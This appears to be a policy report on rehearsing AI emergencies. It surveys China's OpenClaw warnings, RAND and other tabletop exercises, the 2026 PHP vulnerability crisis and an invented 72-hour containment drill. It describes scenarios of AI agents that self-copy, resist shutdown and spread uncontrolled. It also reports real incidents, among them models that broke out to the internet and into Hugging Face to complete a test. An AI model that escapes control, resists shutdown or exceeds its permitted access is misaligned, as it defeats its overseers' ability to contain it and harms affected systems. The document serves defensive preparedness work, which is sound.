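In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. It could run continuously, make its own decisions and use other programs, so its mistakes could do much more damage than a chatbot's wrong answers.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February that misleading instructions, faulty settings or a hostile takeover could cause the OpenClaw agent to act without authorisation. CNCERT warned in March that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body, advised organisations to watch for abnormal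 behaviour and be ready to shut the agent down.

China already had bodies that could issue warnings, and they issued them within weeks of each other. The restrictions look more improvised than the warnings. The emergency guidelines tell a provider to suspend its service, but no provider can switch off every copy of an open-source program that people have installed on their own machines, so the authorities had to work through the users. They could restrict state bodies, but private companies seem to have received mainly advice.

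Zhang and colleagues don't mention anyone grading the incident, activating an emergency plan or taking overall charge. The industry alliance was also still telling organisations to set up a way of responding to emergencies, which suggests that many didn't have one.

OpenClaw was only a partial test, because the official warnings were mostly about what the agent might do. Nobody had to track down thousands of running copies or restore a city's deleted records. A drill could go further by starting with a simulated report that the agent had wiped the files of three city governments overnight. The players would have to find out which other offices were running it and get them to switch it off before the next working day.

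### Has anyone in China held an AI drill?

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Concordia AI's newsletters describe an AI emergency drill by a Chinese ministry, city or company. Some companies may well have held one without publicising it, since a provider has little to gain from telling customers that its staff were slow to shut down a system.

Reports of AI in a drill can also be misleading. In the Guangzhou skyscraper drill, AI helped the commanders, but the emergency was a fire. The Peking University newsletter on the national plan is also about using AI to improve emergency management. Such a drill would rehearse an AI emergency only if the organisers made the AI fail, for instance by having it send fire crews to the wrong floor.

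## How have governments and AI companies rehearsed AI emergencies so far?

Outside China, think tanks, governments and AI companies have rehearsed AI emergencies many times, mostly in tabletop exercises. The players, usually officials and researchers, spend a few hours deciding how to respond to an invented crisis. These exercises are good at revealing what officials don't know and which powers they lack, but they don't show whether anyone could stop an escaped AI agent or a criminal using a model.

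### Early games and a call for drills

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues made an early case for regular AI drills in the United States and considered three emergency scenarios. In the first, a company lets an AI system do much of its research, and the system becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. In the second, a foreign actor steals the trained parameters of a powerful model. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

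Wasil and colleagues worked out on paper, without any players, how the federal government would notice each emergency and what it could do. Their ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside AI companies, and written plans with agreed triggers for activating them. Drills would then show where the plans needed work. Several later exercises, however, mainly revealed that there was no plan to rehearse.

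Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about how AI might develop. They concluded that races to build AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The game is about long-term strategy, so officials can learn little from it about what to do in the first six hours of an attack.

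In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms ran an exercise closer to an emergency drill. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), it was the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. For example, restoring last week's backup will probably fix a hacked database, but last week's copy of a model is no safer than today's if an attacker poisoned its training data months ago.

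### How a RAND session runs

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, has run what is probably the largest series of AI crisis exercises. They are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND calls the format "The Day After" and had used it before, first in studies of nuclear proliferation and then in six exercises between January and June 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes those six exercises, which were about information warfare in a conflict between Iran and the United States.

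An AI session takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and needs no preparation. In the best-documented version, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, when politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. A second briefing describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

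RAND's notetakers record the judgments the decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they thought someone should have written. Analysts then compare the notes from several groups that played the same scenario.

Short sessions are easy to repeat. In October 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios over the previous year, which took up more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page has since put the number of sessions at "hundreds". But two hours is too short to reproduce the fatigue, shift changes and lost messages of a real emergency, and the players get their information from an expert in the room rather than from a confused duty officer on the telephone.

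### Robot Insurgency: who attacked Los Angeles?

Robot Insurgency is RAND's most useful scenario for loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with different players, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

The players first hear that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government confirms that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

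In every session, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against runaway AI agents, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so an early mistake about the attacker would be hard to undo.

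Some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They didn't know which systems were most at risk. The machines also belong to many private companies, and foreign manufacturers made some of them. Some players proposed physical off switches, since an intruder might disable a switch that depended on software. Two groups that discussed the idea worried about security and civil rights. If every delivery robot had a hidden off switch, anyone who learned how to operate it could shut the robots down, not only a government responding to an emergency.

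Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counter-attack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Those weapons might do more damage to hospitals and power stations than the agents had.

Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks officials would use to organise the response. This is easy to overlook around a table, where everyone can hear each other. A functional exercise, with everyone at their usual posts, could expose the oversight within minutes if the organisers cut off the normal phones.

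Players in two groups also argued over whether citizens should help, possibly by destroying machines that might become dangerous. Some feared that people would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both wanted a plan for what to tell the public.

Players in all four sessions thought a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would be valuable. Players also wanted backups for critical infrastructure, rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent, and a government team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model. They recognised that most people with the skills for such a team work at AI companies.

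The results are less representative of the US government than the setting suggests, because 33 of the 50 players in the four sessions were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. One group was all officials, while another had 11 analysts and one government staffer. Agreement across all four groups is therefore more informative than any one group's ideas.

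The method was also likely to produce a long list of gaps, because Smith and colleagues had the notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, including ones the players only implied. A group that thought existing arrangements were good enough would probably still have produced a few gaps. RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both well-known funders of work on AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

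RAND planned to repeat the scenario with some of the gaps filled, for example by giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players still made the same mistakes, the government would know that faster attribution alone didn't help much.

### The disagreements that recurred

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times, and players split over China in a similar way. In the scenario, Beijing starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who were most worried about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who gave more weight to threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

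Two Moonshots is closer to a strategy debate than to an emergency drill, because nobody in its scenario has been hurt by the time the players meet. The players had no independent way to check the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim, which would also be a problem in an emergency.

In the Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI only made existing biological threats worse or changed their nature. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

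Their highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease. This is reassuring for anyone with a limited budget, because a system that detects an unusual virus would also help in a natural outbreak.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), the newest report in the series, covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than existing safety nets could cope. Such a crisis would unfold over months, and neither an attack team nor an emergency switch would be much use against it.

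### Ministers against their own AI company

RAND's European branch used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, helped develop the exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each session.

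In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so restricting the model would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a company the state had helped to build. The ministers also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them about the risks.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions, which took away most of the ministers' influence. They could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but criminals no longer needed its product.

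The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. American officials had similar trouble grading the attack in Cyber Storm IX. The European officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

Among other things, the officials proposed simulating attacks on critical systems, roughly as the Chinese exercises do. Giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk seemed more useful than issuing a general warning or saying nothing. The officials were less sure how widely to share intelligence. Some options involved only a few trusted allies, while others included potential adversaries, who might be suffering the same attacks.

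These sessions were probably the most realistic of the political exercises, because the players had to choose between public safety and a company they had reason to protect. RAND's American scenarios rarely involve such a conflict of interest. *Infinite Potential* and the European report both find that governments depend on AI companies for information, even though the players came from different countries and faced different crises. However, RAND designed both sets of exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the organisers were unrelated.

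### An ambiguous report and an emergency call centre

Other exercises have left less detailed records. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a simulation alongside a conference in Washington. Players represented US bodies such as the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, as well as foreign governments including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later they learned of possible foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and signs that China might have achieved AGI.

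The ambiguity is the best feature of the design. In Robot Insurgency, participants learn who is responsible in the second briefing, whereas a real government might have to act on a worried engineer's message and a few odd log entries. Ordering a shutdown would stop a large company's work for nothing if the engineer was mistaken, but waiting a day for certainty could give the system time to copy itself elsewhere.

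The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) says the players struggled with how to verify the report, contain the system and respond proportionately, but it doesn't say what they decided. It also doesn't mention anyone playing the laboratory's staff, who would know most about the system. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded more cautiously that existing crisis methods "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of such threats.

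On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, met public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts at the emergency operations centre of Fairfax County, Virginia. They discussed how existing AI tools could undermine trust in emergency services or disrupt their work, with effects ranging from slow responses to long shutdowns. If software made hundreds of convincing calls about house fires in one evening, for example, dispatchers could not ignore them, and crews would take longer to reach real fires.

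In the Center for AI Policy's press release *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the group's director calls the discussions a "wake-up call" and says the threat is outpacing preparations. The release gives no decisions or specific failures to support this, and the group was campaigning for stronger AI rules. Still, the exercise included people who would be on duty in an emergency, which many national security exercises don't. A dispatcher can say how many calls the centre handles in an hour, which a former deputy secretary is unlikely to know.

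### What governments have tried

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day AI scenarios exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the discussions.

Britain has also prepared for AI emergencies outside the European exercises it helped develop. In July 2026 its Government Office for Science published five possible AI futures for officials to test their policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). These are only a starting point from which departments could prepare an exercise. In October the government announced a wider package of protections (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). *UK Government Announces Sweeping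 New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists new incident response among the plans.

Large cyber exercises also prepare governments for some kinds of AI misuse, even when the scenario isn't about AI. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in June with more than 5,000 participants and simulated attacks on railways and shipping. The exercise was the first test of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private specialists who can help after a major attack. A port would need the same specialists if a criminal had used an AI model to write the attack code.

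In a NATO simulation described by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, players in Poland and in their home countries struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and an observer said that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". FDD wants NATO to adapt its exercises to attacks that use AI. Such attacks would leave even less time to find the right person in another ministry.

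On 21 July 2026 CSIS, another Washington think tank, held a game in which members of two US House committees competed against an AI agent. The members defended American transport during a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. The agent, called Red Kraken, played Beijing, using Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, and no real network was involved. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or the data it uses, such as software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

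The Americans first spread their tokens widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When the players protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect the ports with shippers. In the third round it attacked undefended AI logistics software, aiming to corrupt the information people used to make decisions.

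CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the agent made the game more realistic, since each defensive choice revealed priorities that the attacker could exploit. That seems right, but the agent appears to have moved after seeing the American defences, and an attacker with that advantage can usually find a weak spot among ten targets. The players' failure to protect everything was therefore partly a result of the rules. The game also does not show that Beijing would make the same choices as an agent trained on its past operations. CSIS has an interest in the success of such games, because it recommended that Congress fund them and work with think tanks such as CSIS.

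### What the AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the political consequences of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

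The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. They also expected divisions within the party and fear of harming an economy that depended heavily on AI investment. The work focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

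Handling the political aftermath of an AI emergency is a different task from containing it or restoring services such as water. A company rehearses the aftermath when its executives decide who will testify to Congress and which bill to support. To rehearse containment, its engineers would have to find every running copy of an agent, cancel the agent's passwords and persuade a cloud provider to disconnect a customer at night.

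Planning for the aftermath still has some public value. Politicians may pass a law within weeks of a disaster, and they will write a better one if they understand the technology. But the companies also want to protect their business, so Congress shouldn't rely on them alone for its preparation.

The companies may be rehearsing containment too. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, which it does not consider inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that the planning included testing for worst cases, but OpenAI's wording suggests a tabletop exercise more than a technical drill. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone timed a shutdown or found a fault in the shutdown process.

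By then the companies had some real incidents to learn from. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the British minister for AI, describes several that summer in which agents took consequential actions their operators hadn't intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had each reported cases. In one that CSIS describes, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to complete the test.

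These incidents would make good material for containment drills. Organisers could give the staff on duty only the alerts that were available at the time, then measure how long they take to work out what is happening and whom to warn. This would be harder for the staff than it is for executives who are told in the scenario's first sentence that an AI system is responsible.

### Tested against the Chinese method

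Four features of China's national cyber exercises are useful for comparison: the attackers choose their own route, the systems are real, judges award points, and owners face pressure to repair what the attackers found.

| Exercise | Opponent | Real systems | Score | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's American series | Prepared scenario in two turns | No | No | No; wishes go into public reports |
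| RAND Europe's cabinet exercises | Prepared scenario in two turns | No | No | No; recommendations only |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | People playing other governments | No | None reported | None reported |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Prepared scenarios for discussion | No, though it took place at a working emergency centre | None reported | None reported |
| Red Kraken, 2026 | AI agent that adapted to the players | No | Yes, by tokens | No; recommendations to Congress |
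| AI companies' exercises, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Red Kraken comes closest to China's live-fire exercises, with an adaptive opponent and a score. The Institute for Security and Technology's players could also surprise one another to some extent, since some represented rival governments. RAND's sessions have a pre-written second turn, so the AI agents spread no matter how good the players' first decisions are.

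The lack of a score isn't always a weakness. Judges can confirm that an attack team has taken over a server, but they would struggle to score a decision to trust Beijing. Scoring a cabinet exercise might simply reward players who agreed with the organisers.

A duty to fix the weaknesses a drill exposes would be more valuable, but it is harder to arrange for AI emergencies than for cyber attacks. When an attack team gets into a bank through one of its old servers, the bank can replace the server. RAND's players found that the US government couldn't selectively shut down dangerous machines, a weakness that no single agency or company could fix. A president or a legislature has to decide who is responsible for the repair before anyone can enforce it.

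Some of these gaps, however, are small enough to test on real systems. An agency could telephone twenty data-centre operators on a Sunday night and ask each to find the person with authority to disconnect a customer, without disconnecting anyone. An operator that took four hours to answer would know it needed a faster way to reach that person.

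## What would a drill for AI misuse need to simulate?

AI-assisted hacking is the easiest kind of AI misuse to rehearse, because authorised attackers can carry out real attacks and stop when the organisers tell them to. A drill would still have to go beyond China's exercises, since an AI-assisted attack could hit dozens of organisations in one night and an AI company might hold some of the best evidence. Nobody can safely stage an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, so a biological drill has to concentrate on the response.

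An emergency in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, shows what a realistic cyber scenario might contain. The people who found the flaws with AI reported them, so it wasn't a case of misuse, but criminals with similar tools could have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the work on PHP, traces the emergency back to 2024 in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). That year, a developer repairing something else noticed signs of a memory problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked causing other trouble. The security team decided by consensus, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

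On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI models, as Krazit explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). With a language model's help, Calif found that the old memory problem could let a stranger take over a server, and told the PHP team on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The team then had about ten weeks to prepare a fix in secret, for release on 22 October.

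News of the flaws leaked shortly before the release. On 17 October somebody tried to exploit them on an Amazon decoy system, and Amazon couldn't tell how the intruder knew about them, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread even after Calif deleted it, as Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

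The Foundation brought the release forward to 21 October. Earlier that day Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, shipped it to its own customers. This protected those customers but let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the decision. ericlbarnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't withstand scrutiny. The official fix was public by 13:44 UTC, the time on WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026).

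Many organisations limited access to their sites while they installed it. The Dutch cybersecurity agency went offline, as did the Internet Archive and some of Wikipedia's systems. Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026) also lists the websites of France's interior ministry and public network services run by Finland's state IT provider. Most of the 32 British services were offline as a precaution, and the prime minister's office said no large public-facing service was affected. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline.

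Attackers moved quickly, but few seem to have succeeded. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by early the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters they hadn't seen an attack succeed. Amazon said attackers were widely exploiting the flaws, though it couldn't say whether the attempts it had seen would have worked on real websites. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass exploitation.

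At the end of October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. The shutdowns and quick repairs may have prevented such a wave, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit, as a German official suggested. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

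### What to keep from the Chinese method, and what to add

A drill for AI-assisted hacking could keep most of the Chinese method, including authorised and monitored attackers, the halt rule, scoring and repairs. Retesting the repairs would be especially useful. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them because an October fix was incomplete.

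Speed is harder to reproduce safely. After the PHP announcement, one research team built a working attack in less than a day. An AI agent that tries thousands of things an hour might crash a hospital's records system before a judge noticed, so the organisers should let it attack at full speed only on a cyber range. On working networks, human attackers could break in slowly over several weeks, and the organisers could then set off all the alarms on the same night so that the defenders face a sudden rush.

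The organisations also need to compete for help, whereas in China's exercises each mainly defends its own network. If 20 hospitals call a national agency that has five response crews, someone has to decide which 15 wait. Some of the calls should also be false alarms. Between July and October 2026, the PHP security team worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, while it published details of 15 real flaws.

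The biggest addition is evidence that the defenders don't have. Suppose a hospital notices a strange login. The developer of the AI model may have records of a user asking for help with that hospital's software, and a cloud provider may know who rented the computer behind the login and which credit card they used. None of the three can see the whole attack. The organisers could rehearse this by inventing records for each company, which would avoid using real customers' conversations. Investigators would get the records only if they asked the right company and had the legal authority to do so.

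AI developers' existing deadlines for reporting incidents are slow for an attack of this kind. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California when people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could meet most of these deadlines and still be too late to help the next hospital, so a drill should time the first useful phone call as well as the formal report.

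### An invented 72-hour drill

This example and its numbers are invented. Thirty organisations take part: 12 hospitals, 10 city governments and 8 water companies. The organisers also recruit an AI developer, a cloud provider, a maker of widely used web software, the police, the national cyber agency and a few ministries.

In the story, a criminal gang has used the developer's model to find a flaw in the web software. The flaw is fictional, so nobody has to leave a real one open. In the three weeks before the drill, the attack team gets into the working networks by any permitted route it can find and leaves a harmless marker in each. Any destructive attacks take place on a replica of one hospital's network. Players who want to disconnect a real service only have to show that they could, and the organisers record how long it took.

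| Hour | Inject | Decision | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, alarms go off at three hospitals | Duty staff: whether to call for help | Minutes until the first call outside the hospital |
| 3 | Nine more organisations report intruders, but four are mistaken | Cyber agency: whether this is one attack, and where to send its five crews | Time to connect the real cases; crews sent to false alarms |
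| 6 | A researcher identifies the flaw, but the fix will take 18 hours | Cyber agency: whether to warn everyone or only hospitals and water companies | Owners who can say within two hours whether they use the software |
| 9 | The AI developer finds four accounts that seem to belong to the gang | Developer and police: whether to cut them off or watch them | Time from the first request to a useful answer; records saved |
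| 14 | The cloud provider finds 60 machines the gang is using, ten of which it took over from a clinic | Provider: which machines to disconnect | Time to reach someone with authority; harm to the clinic |
| 18 | News of the flaw leaks on a web forum | Software maker: whether to release the fix before testing is complete | Time to the first public advice; contradictions between agencies |
| 24 | The fix is ready, but eight organisations have versions too old to receive it | Owners: which services to switch off | Essential services still running |
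| 36 | A new shift takes over, and the gang returns to two hospitals that have installed the fix | Hospitals: whether to clean their systems or rebuild them | Facts lost at the handover; owners who had checked for earlier intruders |
| 48 | Journalists ask why the AI model is still available | Ministers: whether to restrict it | Time to establish who has the legal power |
| 72 | The organisers end the attack | All participants: who will repair what, and by when | Repairs that pass a retest a month later |

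Several of these problems come from the PHP emergency. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it was in place. The old versions at hour 24 are also realistic. AsiaOne cites data from the internet intelligence firm Censys in which about 1.5 million of 2.6 million hosts reported a version of PHP that had no fix.

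The leak at hour 18 forces the kind of choice that Chainguard faced. Releasing the fix early protects customers who install it at once but also shows the gang's rivals where to look. The organisers should write down the consequences of each choice in advance. Otherwise they may be tempted to invent a disastrous outcome for a choice they disliked.

The organisers should also sometimes run a version where the attack turns out to be weak. If the worst always happens, players will learn to switch everything off as soon as they hear about a flaw. A hospital that closes its booking system for two days over a minor threat should lose points, because the closure would make patients miss appointments.

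### Cutting off the gang or watching it

The hardest decision comes at hour 9. If the developer closes the four accounts, the gang loses the model's help immediately. But it also learns that someone has noticed, so it may open new accounts, wipe its rented machines and disappear. If the police watch the accounts for six hours, they may discover which organisations the gang plans to attack next, but the gang may get into another hospital in the meantime.

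The developer can copy its existing records before it does anything else, and the cloud provider can do the same with its machines. This shouldn't take long if the companies have practised it. They then have to choose between stopping the gang immediately and waiting for evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as the name of the next target. A possible compromise is for the developer to keep the accounts open but block help with hacking, although the gang could notice that too.

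The organisers could compare the choices by having two groups play hours 9 to 24 separately. In the group that cuts the accounts off, the gang breaks into no more hospitals, but investigators don't find the last five victims until hour 22. In the group that waits, investigators find those victims by hour 15, but the gang locks one more hospital's records on the replica. These outcomes are invented, so they can't show which choice is better. Judges should ask whether the person deciding had the authority, knew the downsides of each choice, and could explain the decision to the hospital's director afterwards.

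A sensible plan would probably have the developer cut off the accounts at once if patients were in danger, and otherwise let the police ask for a short delay. The players should learn before the drill who can approve the delay and when it expires. Without an expiry time, a six-hour watch could easily last all weekend, because each new clue would be a reason to wait for another.

Owners face a smaller version of the same problem when they repair their systems. In the PHP emergency, Britain's cyber agency told organisations that couldn't update or switch off immediately to look for signs of a break-in before they updated. A fix keeps new intruders out but doesn't necessarily remove one who is already inside. In the drill, the two hospitals at hour 36 have installed the fix and assume they are safe.

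### If nobody can switch the model off

In the open-weight version of the drill, the gang has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers. The story is the same until hour 9, when the developer tells the police that it released the model eight months ago and that 400,000 people have downloaded it. The developer has no accounts to close and no records of what the gang asked.

If the gang runs the model on rented machines, the cloud provider can still disconnect them, although the gang can move its copy elsewhere. If the gang owns the hardware, the police have to find the building. At hour 14 the organisers could therefore change the scenario, replacing the 60 machines with an address in a country that takes about three weeks to answer legal requests.

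The defenders now have to rely on things they control. They can share the signs of an intrusion, install the fix, disconnect important systems from the internet and treat patients from paper records for a few days. The drill would then put more weight on how many hours a hospital can work safely without its computers, and less on how quickly the developer answers.

The developer can still help. Its engineers know what the model does well and where it tends to fail, and they could run their own copy on a cyber range to look for flaws in the defenders' software before the gang finds them. Players may overlook this if they think of the developer only as a company that can switch the model off. At hour 48, ministers may also want to ban the model. The organisers should ask them how a ban would affect copies that criminals already have.

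It would be worth running both versions with similar teams to test whether the national plan depends too heavily on one company's cooperation. It does if the hospitals cope when the developer can cut the gang off but collapse when it can't. The PHP emergency was closer to the open-weight version in one respect, because once the video and the fix were public, no one could withdraw the knowledge, and website owners had to repair or disconnect their own servers.

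### Biological misuse: rehearse the response

There is no pathogen equivalent of an attack team breaking into a bank's network, taking a screenshot and leaving. Making a dangerous pathogen to test the defences would create the danger the drill was supposed to prevent, and a command post couldn't call off an outbreak. Even a team that only planned the work would leave behind instructions that somebody could steal. A closed laboratory wouldn't solve this, because an accident there could start a real outbreak, and the drill would reveal little about how a city's doctors would respond.

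The scenario should therefore start after the attackers have done their work and leave out the technical details. In a drill based on the biological scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the developer's staff could receive a one-page note on a Friday evening saying that reviewers believe a user has had serious help from its model towards making a pathogen. The note can leave out the conversation itself, because staff don't need to read it to decide whom to call.

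The drill should test that call first. The developer may know the police's number but not the health authority's, and the health authority's duty officer may never have heard of the developer. Wasil and colleagues want governments to settle agencies' responsibilities in advance, because AI emergencies can cut across departments. The organisers could measure how long the warning takes to reach a doctor who can act on it, and how much of the information is lost along the way. If "a user may be trying to make a pathogen" reaches the doctor as "an AI company has a data problem", the hospitals won't start looking for unusual cases.

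Organisers can measure laboratory capacity more easily, by sending harmless samples labelled as part of the drill. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that five laboratories can each test 60 samples a day and hospitals send them 900 on Monday morning. The laboratories would need three days to test them all, or two if night shifts raised their combined capacity from 300 to 450 a day. Organisers might also discover that all five buy an essential chemical from the same supplier, or that couriers don't collect on Sundays. They should keep enough capacity free for real patients, and halt the drill if a real outbreak begins.

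Health officials also have to warn the public before they know much. The organisers could give them three uncertain test results and 40 minutes to write a warning, then show it to 200 volunteers and ask what they would do. If the warning was meant to keep people at home and 60 volunteers say they would go straight to hospital, officials need to rewrite it. This test costs little and doesn't frighten the public.

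None of this would show whether doctors could recognise the first patients in a real attack. To test this, the organisers could give emergency doctors invented case notes, with a few suspicious cases hidden among ordinary flu cases. Most of these tests would also help prepare for a natural outbreak, so a health ministry could justify them even if it doubted that AI would help anyone make a weapon.

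### Mass deception: false messages that escape

Someone could also misuse AI to deceive the public, for example with thousands of convincing fake recordings of a mayor telling residents that the tap water is poisonous. A drill can test how quickly the water company notices, who has the authority to deny the story, and whether local radio stations know which number to call to check it. The players need to see and hear realistic fakes, because a written summary would make the deception too obvious.

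The fakes could leak. A player might send one to a relative as a joke, and anyone who trims a recording can remove the word "exercise" from the start. Confidential material also leaked in the PHP emergency, even though the people involved had good reasons to be careful. One leak was Calif's mistaken video. Another came from a forum user who broke the news early and said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

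Organisers should therefore keep the fakes on a closed network, collect players' phones and have a public correction ready. They should also assume that these precautions will fail, and so use a fictional city, mayor and water company. A leaked recording of the fictional mayor may then confuse a few people, but it won't make anyone afraid to drink their own tap water.

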